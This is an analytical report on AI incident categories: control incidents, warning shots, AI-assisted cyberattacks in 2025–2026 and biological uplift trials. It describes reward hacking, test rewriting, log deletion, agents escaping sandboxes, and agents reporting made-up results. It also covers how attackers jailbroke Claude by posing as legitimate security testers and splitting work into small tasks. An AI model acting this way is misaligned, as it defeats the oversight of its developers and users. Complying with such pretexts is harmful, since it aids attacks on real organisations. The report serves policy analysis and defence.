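# What kind of AI incident could count against frontier development itself

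## Misuse, accident, misalignment, and the remedies each suggests

Frontier development is the training and improvement of the most capable general-purpose AI systems. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, do most of it. Each new model learns first from huge quantities of text and other data, and then through reinforcement learning (RL), in which the developer rewards it for results such as solving a maths problem or writing a program that runs. In the scale-up, the companies repeat this process with more computing power and better methods to make the next model more capable. Many of the newest systems work as agents, using tools to run code or send messages over many steps, often with nobody watching each step.

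AI systems now cause incidents, some harmful and some only alarming, and people can draw opposite lessons from the same incident. One person may see a criminal to arrest or an engineer who left a security gap. Another may see a sign that nobody should train a more capable system until somebody understands this one. Either reading can be reasonable, and which one fits depends mostly on what caused the incident.

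### Three kinds of incident

Misuse is harm that a person directs an AI system to do or uses it to do. Suppose a man tells an agent to pose as a bank's fraud department and ask three thousand of the bank's customers for their passwords. The agent writes the letters, and some customers reply.

An accident is unintended harm caused by a faulty set-up, human error or a malfunction, rather than by the goal the system was pursuing. For example, a hospital might use an agent to reorder medicines. If a clerk enters the stock in boxes where the form expects tablets, the agent, working as designed, will order far more medicine than the hospital can use before it expires.

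Visible misalignment is an observed case of a system pursuing something that its developer did not want and that no one told it to pursue. "Pursuing" here refers only to a pattern in what the system does, with no claim about desires or experience. Suppose a company trains an agent to repair software and rewards it whenever the tests pass. When the agent meets a bug it cannot repair, it rewrites the test so that the test passes, then deletes the log entry that records the change. Researchers call rewriting the test reward hacking, which means scoring well by a route the designers did not intend.

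One event can be of two kinds. Suppose the same repair agent runs on a test machine that the engineers wrongly believe is cut off from the internet. The agent finds a connection somebody left open, breaks into another company's server and copies a working repair from there. The open connection is an accident, and the break-in is visible misalignment, since no one asked for it. It would not have happened if the connection had been closed, and might not have happened if the agent had been trained differently. The company running the test has an obvious interest in talking about the connection rather than the agent. Misuse can overlap with misalignment too, as when a thief uses an agent to attack one firm's database and the agent, unasked, also breaks into the firm's supplier.

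Official classifications divide incidents differently. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), slides for a workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposed one category for attacks on AI systems and another for harm caused by their use or failure. The second category includes both misuse and "malfunction", which covers false statements, flattery that feeds a user's delusions, and reward hacking. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of the field, puts specification gaming, which is close to reward hacking, under misalignment and lists accidents separately, alongside race dynamics and indifference. A 2021 scheme reproduced in In-Q-Tel's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) divided incidents only into intentional and unintentional, and listed both "unauthorized decisions" and "user error" as unintentional.

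Classing misalignment as a malfunction matters because a manufacturer can repair a malfunction, whereas misalignment may mean that the manufacturing process routinely produces such behaviour. NIST seems to have recognised the problem. By November 2026, its bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) was listing harms from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions", with unintended actions as a separate item. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the agency is considering one part of its revised guidance for cyberattacks on AI systems and possibly a second for the other harms. It also planned a separate document for highly capable agents that step outside their task during training and testing.

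### Control incidents

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) contains the nearest thing to an official definition of visible misalignment. NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published it as voluntary guidance on 16 October 2026. The agencies write "super intelligence" where most people write "AI", however capable the system is, because an executive order requires it, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.

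On their definition, a control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant, uninstructed actions that compromise limits set by the operator, whether to define the scope of the task or to keep humans able to oversee it. The limits may be explicit or implicit, so an agent can breach one that nobody wrote down. The incident may happen in development, testing or ordinary use, and it need not affect any outside party. A control near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

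An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor any adversary directed the agent to take it, even if the operator set the goal it serves. An operator who tells an agent to get the highest score it can has not told it to break into the scoring computer. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece on the guidance, notes that a system can work toward an approved objective by an unapproved route.

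The mention of adversaries excludes a large class of cases. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides text in something the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows it as if it came from its operator. In a backdoored model, someone has tampered with the model beforehand so that a trigger sets off hidden behaviour. The agencies count the resulting behaviour in both cases as instructed, even though the instruction came from an attacker, so they do not treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. According to a legal analysis of the guidance in the National Law Review, the underlying question is whether the agent itself departed from its mandate.

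A co-founder of the security company Mitiga objected in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the exclusion leaves a blind spot for the affected organisations. That is right from a victim's point of view, since a stolen file is equally stolen whoever gave the order. But the exclusion is useful for deciding whether an incident counts against frontier development, because it removes cases in which some person wanted the result. It does so imperfectly, since a model that obeys a stranger's text on a web page has a weakness that training failed to remove.

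The agencies also compare their definition with the one in US law for a cybersecurity incident, which covers events that jeopardise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems, or that violate security law or policy. In a cybersecurity incident the information or system is the target, while in a control incident the AI system is the source. An agent that breaks into another company's server causes both. An agent that moves money, operates machinery or writes to strangers without permission may cause only a control incident, and a criminal who steals records with an AI tool causes only a cybersecurity incident. The agencies' examples also include an agent exploiting a misconfiguration that human error introduced, so the open connection in the invented case above would not excuse the agent or its developer.

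Four days later, NSA (2026) described the concept in a press release as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. This definition is narrower than the guidance's because it requires a real-world effect, but wider because it includes agents hijacked by injected prompts, which act outside their users' intent. The guidance is the more careful text and the better one to use.

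An event can therefore be an incident, rather than a near miss, even if it causes no harm. In July 2026, during tests by the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, and the maintainer refused it. Eurasia Review treats the episode as a near miss because nobody found any resulting damage. Under the agencies' wording, it looks like a full control incident because the agent had already left its task. A loss of control requires more than a control incident. According to IST's *Q&A* (2026), an interview from the Institute for Security and Technology, the operator must no longer be able to prevent or constrain the outcome. Most control incidents don't meet that definition because they end when somebody switches something off.

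Control incidents and visible misalignment overlap heavily but not completely. A chatbot that flatters a user into a delusion may be misaligned without breaching any limit on its task. Conversely, an agent that goes out of scope because its instructions were vague could cause a control incident, and a better-written instruction might be the only fix needed.

### From a filter to a halt

Remedies differ in how much of the development process they affect. The narrowest is a filter, software that blocks certain requests or answers. It works as long as the developer runs the model on its own computers. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, making it an open-weight model, users can remove the filter and the developer cannot recall the model. Raunak and Cihon list another way to get around a filter, which is to train an uncensored copy on the original model's outputs.

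An access limit determines who may use a capability or, for an agent, which machines and networks it can reach. The October guidance recommends a strict list of permitted connections where possible. It also advises operators to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations". This is a problem for access limits, because they depend on correct configuration.

Liability makes a developer pay for harm after it occurs, which gives the company a reason to be careful but lets it choose its own precautions. Withholding a finished model from the public is a still broader remedy. It does a lot to prevent misuse by outsiders, but much less to address an agent that misbehaves in the company's own tests, because the company still has the agent and may well keep using it.

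These fixes are all narrow because they leave the next training run unchanged. Pausing a training run is the first remedy that interferes with training itself. A pause is temporary and usually one company's decision. The agencies recommend something similar after a control incident: shutting down the affected activity, pausing similar agents, and restarting once the containment demonstrably works. On that view, a pause is part of a repair and ends with it. According to the National Law Review's summary, the agencies also caution that recovery from an incident during training should not reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect. A developer who penalises only the misbehaviour its monitors catch may end up training a model to avoid the monitors.

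The broadest remedy is a general halt to training more capable systems, binding on all the leading developers. In November 2025, the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit, published an example of an international agreement for such a halt, which would cap the scale of AI training and restrict certain research. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), also from MIRI researchers, distinguishes between halting and being able to halt. Governments would first need the means to stop dangerous AI work, and the paper urges them to build those means now. It finds an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in every path it considers except the one with an "off switch" and a halt.

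Some remedies fall between a pause by one company and a halt for everyone. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported in his newsletter on a 2026 statement by some 1,337 employees of AI companies, who asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not say how much that development should be slowed.

A developer can also change the training, for instance by correcting the reward that taught the repair agent to tamper with tests. This remedy is hard to place on the scale because it alters the next training run, which makes it more than a narrow fix, but doesn't stop development. When an incident really does come from training, it is the strongest alternative to a halt.

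### Three questions for every case

1. Did the cause lie in a person's instruction, in the set-up, or in what training produced?
2. Would a fix that leaves the next training run untouched have prevented it?
3. Does the danger grow with capability?

These questions come from this report and are not an agency's test. An incident counts most heavily against scaling up when its cause lies in what training produced, no narrow fix would have prevented it, and the danger grows as systems become more capable. Other combinations of answers give weaker reasons against scaling up, or no reason at all.

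The hospital order gives none. The cause was a form, a check on units would have prevented it, and a more capable agent might well have noticed that something was off. (It might also have had authority over more of the hospital, so even here the third answer has some give in it.)

The bank letters are a less simple case. A man's instruction caused the fraud, and a filter might have stopped him. But a more capable system would write better letters and do more with the replies, so the danger grows with capability. If the man used an open-weight model, there may have been no filter. Misuse can therefore count against frontier development even without misalignment, provided that capabilities advance faster than every means of restricting them. One fraud does not establish that defences have fallen behind in this way.

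With the repair agent, the second question has two answers. Locking the test file would have prevented this incident, but the agent would still look for such openings, and the next may be one that nobody thought to lock. The third question is also open. A more capable agent can find more routes and hide them better, but it may also need them less often or better understand what its developer meant. Even if every answer points toward training, somebody who favours a halt still has to explain why developers could not correct the training and carry on. One incident rarely settles that. The same behaviour returning after several attempts to train it out would be stronger evidence.

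Outsiders seldom have the evidence needed to answer the first question. Investigators would want to rerun the agent with the set-up corrected and read the records of what it did. Eurasia Review warns against accepting an agent's fluent account of its own conduct in place of tool logs and network records.

### Evidence and political effect

The strength of the evidence an incident provides can differ from its political effect. A line in a test log might show a system deceiving its monitors, but if only twelve people read it, it may lead to no action. Governments can also respond to an incident that proves very little about its cause.

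People who study the political side of AI incidents use "warning shot" to mean an event short of irreversible catastrophe that shows a larger danger and may prompt action, but usage varies. AI Impacts, a research group with a wiki on the subject, quotes one definition that requires a global catastrophe. It uses "warning signs" for the key events that activists have cited against other technologies and that shaped policy for decades.

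In August 2026 the MIRI team published *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a framework of eight criteria for predicting whether a warning shot will lead to effective action.

- Likely: the event is plausible on present understanding.
- Timely: it comes before the chance of prevention has gone.
- Visceral: people notice it, and it makes an impression.
- Sudden: it happens over a short enough time to feel like a moment. Otherwise people get used to each step.
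- Unexpected: observers see something they had not predicted, and so have cause to revise their beliefs.
- Attributed to AI: people perceive AI as the cause.
- Producing backlash: it turns people against further AI development and does not make them want more of it.
- With a response available: a worked-out policy already exists and has well-placed advocates, and the easier policies have visibly failed.

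The team grades its candidate events on the first seven criteria as pass, uncertain or fail, and leaves out the eighth because it depends little on the event. It concludes that it is quite plausible that no warning shot will ever produce an adequate response, so nobody should wait for one.

The paper does not claim to be neutral. It says that building systems more intelligent than all humans with anything like present understanding would be extremely reckless, and that the existing arguments for an immediate halt are strong. MIRI as a whole announced in 2024 that it aimed to convince the major powers to shut down frontier development worldwide. Success in the framework therefore means restraint, and a disaster that led to a huge and effective programme of AI-assisted defence would fail the backlash criterion. A reader who thinks such a programme would be the right response can ignore the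 scoring and still use the criteria as a forecast.

Strikingly little of the list concerns the truth. Only attribution deals with cause, and the team says explicitly that AI need not actually have been responsible. (Investigators use "attribution" more strictly, to mean establishing that AI brought the event about and which cause within the AI was responsible.) A frightening blackout that people wrongly blamed on an AI system could meet all eight criteria.

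Backlash is probably the hardest response to count on. *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing for a halt, imagines AI companies responding to a terrorist's AI-made bioweapon by saying that the real problem was AI in the wrong hands, and that they must now hurry to build better defences. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result from a mathematical model of a race between developers. A warning shot slows nobody down unless it changes what the racers stand to gain or lose, and it speeds them up if each believes the outcome would be better in its own hands than in its rival's. A shot severe enough to bring in outside liability could help, as could clauses that share out the winner's profits. So liability might do more to slow a race than a company's own pause, even though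 it doesn't directly restrict the next training run. The model is theoretical and uses no data on how real companies behave after a scare.

*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* observes that a near-miss can convince one person that disaster was close and another that the danger was overblown, since nothing bad happened. People still interpret the Cold War's nuclear near-misses both ways.

Others are more hopeful about small events. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that pauses and mandatory oversight may become possible to discuss only after a concrete incident, because governments find it much easier to respond to a demonstrated failure than to a forecast. *Warning shots*, a 2026 post, argues that events less harmful than a catastrophe can draw enough attention when people also work to explain them. It counts the July 2026 breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents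 among these events.

The evidential and political questions overlap most in *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, which treats a case as persuasive when an AI system shows impressive technical ability and is also clearly misaligned. An AI that occasionally writes insecure code does not meet this standard. Neither does one that discusses plans to escape after a user has prompted it hard enough, because, on the first of the three questions, a person's instruction was largely responsible for the behavior.

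## Cyberattacks carried out by people using AI

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on Claude Code, its agent for writing and running software. It traced the activity to a group it labelled GTG-1002, and judged with high confidence that the group was working for the Chinese state. The group had used the agent to target roughly thirty organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a handful of them. These details come from Anthropic's own report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

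Human operators chose the targets and built a framework around Claude Code that split each intrusion into small jobs for several copies of the agent. The agents surveyed a target's systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. The operators stepped in at a few points to approve the break-in, the use of stolen passwords and the choice of data to take. In one example, the agent worked for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes.

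Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In a shorter summary under the same title, it estimates that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. (The summary first gave the AI's speed as thousands of requests per second, which Anthropic corrected the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second.) These shares of the work are little evidence of who was responsible. On the first of the three questions, the cause was a person's instruction, because no agent decided to spy on anyone.

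Claude was trained to refuse this kind of work. The operators got around this by claiming to work for legitimate security firms testing defences, and by keeping each job small enough to look harmless by itself. Anthropic eventually detected the activity because it was so persistent. The company's response did not require a change to the next training run. Over the next ten days it banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Afterwards it improved its classifiers, the software that flags malicious requests, and began building systems to catch autonomous attacks earlier.

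The agent also made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. This unreliability gave the victims some protection, but developers are working hard to make agents more reliable, which would remove that protection.

### Mexico, and the operations that followed

A breach of Mexican government agencies that began in December 2025 seems to have done much more damage. According to Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, an unknown Claude user took 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. The victims Gambit named include the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute, several state governments and Monterrey's water utility, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). SC Media's *Hacker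 exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies* reports that Claude Code executed about 75 per cent of the remote commands.

Some of this is disputed. The electoral institute said it had found no breach, and the state of Jalisco denied any breach of its systems. SC Media describes a single hacker, while Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* describes a small group. Gambit published its research on the day it announced $61 million in funding, so it had a reason to want attention. But Anthropic investigated the claims, shut down the activity and banned the accounts, which leaves little doubt that the misuse happened.

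The hacker used a method much like GTG-1002's, claiming to be looking for flaws to earn a legitimate bug bounty. Claude objected when told to delete logs, since an honest tester has no reason to hide anything. The hacker then stopped arguing and supplied a detailed playbook, and Claude went along with it. When Claude got stuck, the hacker turned to ChatGPT. Gambit says ChatGPT gave useful advice, but OpenAI says its tools refused.

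Gambit found the conversations while searching for traces that attackers had left in public. Anthropic seems to have acted on Gambit's findings, which suggests that its own monitoring had missed weeks of activity.

AI-assisted intrusions in Mexico continued after the bans. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, followed a campaign there from April to June 2026 that affected a transport organisation, federal ministries and water utilities. The researchers link the campaign to Gambit's findings but don't say outright that the same person was behind both. The attackers had set up their own interface for using several commercial models, which makes a ban by any one company less disruptive.

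Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, reports that GTG-1002's way of working has spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. A Russian espionage group targeted more than twenty organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Another group, which included two Chinese undergraduates, targeted about fifty. Criminals who broke into one software provider took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A single French-speaking activist targeted 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations, broke into at least 14, and ran the campaign for a month on stolen API keys, the codes that give a customer's software access to a model.

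Anthropic also notes that a human directed every step in several of the most serious cases, which is a reason not to treat autonomy as a measure of harm. It adds that no operation depended on an entirely novel technique, which is a little hard to reconcile with its own case studies. In those, the activist exploited a previously undocumented flaw, and the group with the students found more than a dozen possible new ones in a month. Perhaps Anthropic means that these new flaws were open to familiar kinds of attack. Either way, the main change it describes is economic, because one person can now do work that used to need a skilled team.

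### Why the remedies were bans and detection

In all of these cases a person wanted the result, so the companies tried to stop the person. Training a model to refuse all such work would also block legitimate users, because a security tester hired by a bank asks for many of the same things as a thief who wants to rob it. A company can judge who is asking and what they do with the answers better from an account's whole history than from one request, so the companies monitored accounts and banned some of them. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber activity.

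A company can ban an account quickly and reverse the ban if it was a mistake. But bans tend to come after some of the damage is done, and the account's owner can open another. Someone using a stolen API key also appears to the company to be the customer it was stolen from.

Some of the response involves the model itself. According to Claims Journal, an Anthropic representative said that the company feeds examples of abuse back into Claude, and that Claude Opus 4.6 contains probes that can disrupt misuse. These measures make it harder to distinguish a narrow fix from a change in training, but they are meant to make the model harder to abuse without making it less capable.

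Liability is another remedy. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is investigating OpenAI. He accepts that frontier models can be legitimate tools for cyber defence, but says the law should hold developers accountable if they fail to ensure that their models don't carry out or enable attacks (Mawson, 2026, *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time*).

### Does defence need the same abilities?

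In its 2025 report, Anthropic asked why AI models should continue to be developed and released if people can misuse them on this scale. It answered that the abilities that made Claude useful in the attacks "also make it crucial for cyber defense", and added that its investigators had used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the case.

Attackers and defenders can find the same flaws in a widely used program, and a flaw is useless to attackers once the maker has repaired it and users have installed the repair. A stronger model therefore helps defenders if they get it first and can act on what it finds.

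Defenders have mostly had the first advantage, because the most capable models have been ones that developers kept on their own computers. Fixing the flaws these models find is harder. A model might find twenty flaws in an afternoon, but a water utility with two technicians still has to install twenty repairs without interrupting the supply. Many of the attacks in Anthropic's 2026 report used stolen passwords, unpatched equipment and phishing. Organisations knew how to guard against these long before they had AI, but they lacked the time and staff. Agents that could safely install patches would help a lot, and they are probably the best hope for Anthropic's argument.

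Anthropic's later evidence is less encouraging. The Russian group had agents test its malware against security products and rebuild it until the products no longer detected it. Defenders used to make more work for an attacker each time they learned to recognise a tool. Anthropic now says that "AI has inverted the cost back onto defenders", and that capable attackers can, at least in theory, get around new detections faster than defenders can produce them.

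The argument's strength also depends on who would have to stop. If Anthropic stopped alone, its rivals would carry on, attackers would keep the tools they have, and its customers would lose a means of defence. The argument is much weaker against a halt that binds everyone, because the next generation of models would make possible many of the attacks it would defend against. The argument would still have some force, because published models would stay in use, and defenders would lose their head start if the halt let weaker developers catch up with the frontier. But the threat would grow much more slowly, and defenders could spend years repairing their systems.

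Repeated harm could defeat the argument even for a single company. Suppose developers gave hospitals, utilities and banks each new model several months before anyone else, and losses from AI-assisted attacks still rose three models in a row. The natural conclusion would be that the head start was too short or that defenders couldn't use it, and that a fourth model would probably make things worse. A single breach can't show this, and neither can a rising count of banned accounts, which could as easily reflect better detection as more crime.

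### The case against development, and the reply

People who think misuse counts against frontier development have a stronger argument in the weakness of safeguards than in any one of these breaches. GTG-1002 and the Mexican hacker both talked their way past the safeguards on hosted models. Open-weight models have even weaker protections, because nobody can ban their users and those users can often undo the training to refuse.

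In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated how long open-weight models take to match frontier models' cyber abilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models on 70 short tasks and a set of simulated networks. One of the networks requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. On the 32-step attack, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI concludes that the leading open-weight models trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

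DeepSeek's model sometimes refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again. A full run with it on a simulated network cost an estimated $1.19, compared with roughly $85 for either Claude model.

According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models could do apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023, and in 2025 they began completing tasks that typically need ten or more years of experience. OpenAI has since designated GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level of cyber capability.

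A company that trains a frontier model therefore also helps determine what criminals can download a few months later, even if it never publishes the model. Its competitors learn from the model what is possible, and they may also train on its outputs. Michael Kratsios, a US science adviser, has accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of training its open model Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. On this view, controls on the original model only delay the problem, which has to be stopped at the training stage.

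AISI's estimate doesn't fully support that conclusion. Its simulated networks had no active defenders, and AISI considers the results on them weaker evidence than those on the short tasks. It also warns that the estimate doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Later tests of Kimi K3 leave some doubt. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 averaged 32.2 per cent on a test of exploiting browser flaws, against 76.2 per cent for the leading US models with their safeguards switched off. The US models gained full control in 20 of the 41 tasks and Kimi K3 in none. But Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, and it helped with offensive work without objecting.

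The main reply to the misuse case is that it supports controls on release. A model that stays on its developer's computers, with its offensive abilities open only to vetted defenders, is of very little use to criminals. Some evidence suggests that such controls work. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, whose safeguards greatly reduce their ability to do harmful cyber work, although it can only report what it detected. One criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to access an unreleased Claude model, and all failed. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 may be weak at cyberattacks because Anthropic's filters kept such material out of the outputs Moonshot allegedly copied. If this conjecture is right, the filters on a hosted model also limited the abilities of a model trained on its outputs.

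A ban on publishing models above some tested level of cyber ability would therefore address most of the concern about misuse while letting defenders keep the models they use. It would have to bind Chinese developers as well as American ones, which is a serious obstacle, but a halt to frontier development would face the same obstacle and ask far more of everyone. The best argument for a halt is that a single theft or defector can completely defeat a ban on publishing, while a model that was never trained can't be stolen. If criminals used a stolen copy of a frontier model, that would be a much stronger reason to restrict training than what happened in Mexico.

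### Who gets the blame

In 2021 criminals broke into the computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries petrol and jet fuel to the southeastern United States, and held its billing systems to ransom. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down anyway. Drivers queued for petrol, panic-bought it and paid higher prices. The company paid a ransom of $4.4 million. President Biden said the culprits were probably living in Russia, and his administration imposed new security rules on pipeline operators.

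Capable AI agents did not exist then. But if agents had done nine-tenths of the work, the queues would have been the same, and the political reaction would very likely have been the same too. Investigators might have found the AI's part in the logs weeks later, when the public was already blaming a foreign gang and a careless company. If the attacker were a state, it would draw even more of the anger. For example, if China shut down an American pipeline during a crisis over Taiwan, few people in Washington would propose training weaker models in response.

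The Mexican breach, by contrast, may have exposed the records of more people than live in Mexico today, and the AI's part in it was well documented, but it didn't disrupt daily life. Even physical disruption can pass quickly. In 2015 a cyberattack cut the power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security field remember it.

The problem is worse because people are used to cyberattacks. Of the eight criteria for an effective warning shot, cyber misuse does especially badly on suddenness and surprise, because people had heard of attacks on pipelines and power grids long before AI could help with them. In November 2025, an espionage campaign run largely by AI was a first. Ten months later, comparable operations filled much of an Anthropic report, and some were the work of one person. In July 2026 a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota, and a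 month later it was still unclear whether AI had been involved. So many attackers now use AI that confirmation of its involvement might have received little news coverage.

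## A hypothetical pandemic made with AI help

People discussing severe AI misuse often return to one imagined case, in which someone makes a dangerous pathogen with the help of an AI system and releases it. This is partly because a pandemic, unlike one more cyberattack, would be impossible to overlook.

According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, there had been no AI-enabled biological attack as of February 2026. In October, Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reported no public evidence that an AI agent had started a bioweapons project on its own initiative.

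Successful biological attacks are very rare. Most people don't want to commit terrorism, as the researcher David Manheim told Transformer, and the few who do seldom have the necessary training in biology. The fear is that AI will make up for the missing training. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that there may be many malicious but otherwise average people who could rent the expertise they lack.

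### What the trials found

Researchers call the difference an AI system makes to what a person can do "uplift". Early studies looked at written answers and plans, and found little uplift. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes an OpenAI test of GPT-4 with 100 participants that showed at most a mild, statistically insignificant gain over the internet alone. A RAND exercise found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without AI.

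The best evidence on practical work comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues' *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to work through tasks that together stand in for producing a virus, without teaching them how to do the work. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

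The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). This is only weak reassurance, because so few people in either group finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 and 19 per cent. With the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. One or two lucky participants could change the result, according to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

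Hong and colleagues then pooled the data from all the tasks, an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI may have made no difference or even slightly reduced the chance of success, but it looks unlikely to have made success much more than two and a half times as likely. The group with AI did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

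One possible reason the models didn't help more is that laboratory work depends on skills people learn by watching and doing. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. Bad advice may also have held participants back. SecureBio and RAND later reviewed the participants' transcripts and found frequent incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. A more accurate model would fix the bad advice, but it might do little for people who lack practical skill. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, a null result from mid-2025 is rather weak evidence about the models of late 2026, and the researchers warn against treating their figures as a worst case.

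AI help has shown much larger effects on work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it. *Novice Uplift?*, a critique, points out that this was a rise from about 5 to 17 per cent, so most answers were still wrong. But the models often did better alone than the novices did with them, which suggests the participants were holding the models back. A person who learned to rely on the model more, or an agent that needed less from the person, could get further.

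The newest result, and the hardest to use, comes from Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), which describes a small trial of whether Beam, the company's new model, gave novices more help than Kimi K3 in writing a plan. The differences were not statistically significant. Reflection concluded that neither model offers novices material help, but the trial doesn't support that conclusion. A small trial can easily miss a real effect, and comparing two models can't show how much either helps relative to having no model. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials, which would be more informative.

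Olvera's *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* gives a general reason for doubt. If a project has seven steps and each has an even chance of working, the whole project succeeds less than once in a hundred attempts, and help with one or two steps hardly changes that. But the same arithmetic can also be a reason for worry. If AI raised the chance of success at every step from 50 to 70 per cent, about the 1.4-fold gain in the pooled estimate, the project would succeed roughly eight times in a hundred. The trial showed no such compounding, since the gain for the core sequence was only about 1.3-fold in the researchers' model. Still, modest help with every step could be more dangerous than a lot of help with the planning.

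### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic distinguishes two levels of danger. A CB-1 model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain known chemical or biological weapons. A CB-2 model could replace the rare specialists needed to develop new ones. Anthropic's June 2026 safety report, *Claude Fable 5*, covers both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company treated the new model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2 as well.

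The CB-1 finding is partly a precaution and doesn't mean that anyone has watched a novice build a weapon with Claude. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that the leading developers tightened their safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help a novice do this. The finding can therefore be compatible with the weak results of the laboratory trial, which in any case tested older models.

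The CB-2 finding depends heavily on Anthropic's own judgement. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later model, agrees that the model probably falls short of the threshold. But it notes that fewer than ten experts may have done the most important evaluations, and that Anthropic disclosed no independent check. The threshold used to refer to help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, it now requires a model to substitute for world-leading expertise. Anthropic calls this a clarification, though the new wording sounds harder to meet.

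Overall, the evidence suggests that a novice with a chatbot is unlikely to cause a pandemic today. It is much less reassuring about trained people with money, whom nobody has studied in a comparable trial, or about the next few generations of models.

### Tracing a pandemic back to a model

Of the eight criteria for an effective warning shot, a pandemic would easily meet those on shock and surprise but would probably fail on attribution. Suppose a new virus is spreading and someone did make it with a chatbot's help. Investigators would have to establish several things, and they could get stuck on any of them.

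The first question would be whether the virus came from nature, a laboratory accident or an attack. COVID-19 killed an estimated 20 million people, and its origin is still unsettled after nearly seven years. A group of 27 experts set up by the World Health Organization (WHO) identified four credible hypotheses, according to ETV Bharat's *WHO Calls On All Nations To Share Evidence To Unearth Origin* (2026). China never gave the group the records it requested on animals sold in Wuhan's markets and on the city's laboratories. Space Daily's *WHO urges US to share Covid origins intel* reports that the WHO also asked the United States for its intelligence on the virus's origin and received nothing.

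In early 2026, 23 experts wrote in *Nature* that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin for COVID, but that certainty is impossible without more information. Wain-Hobson disputed even this cautious summary in *WHO wordplay on COVID origins*, arguing that if so much evidence is missing, any lean towards one answer is premature. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory leak as the true origin.

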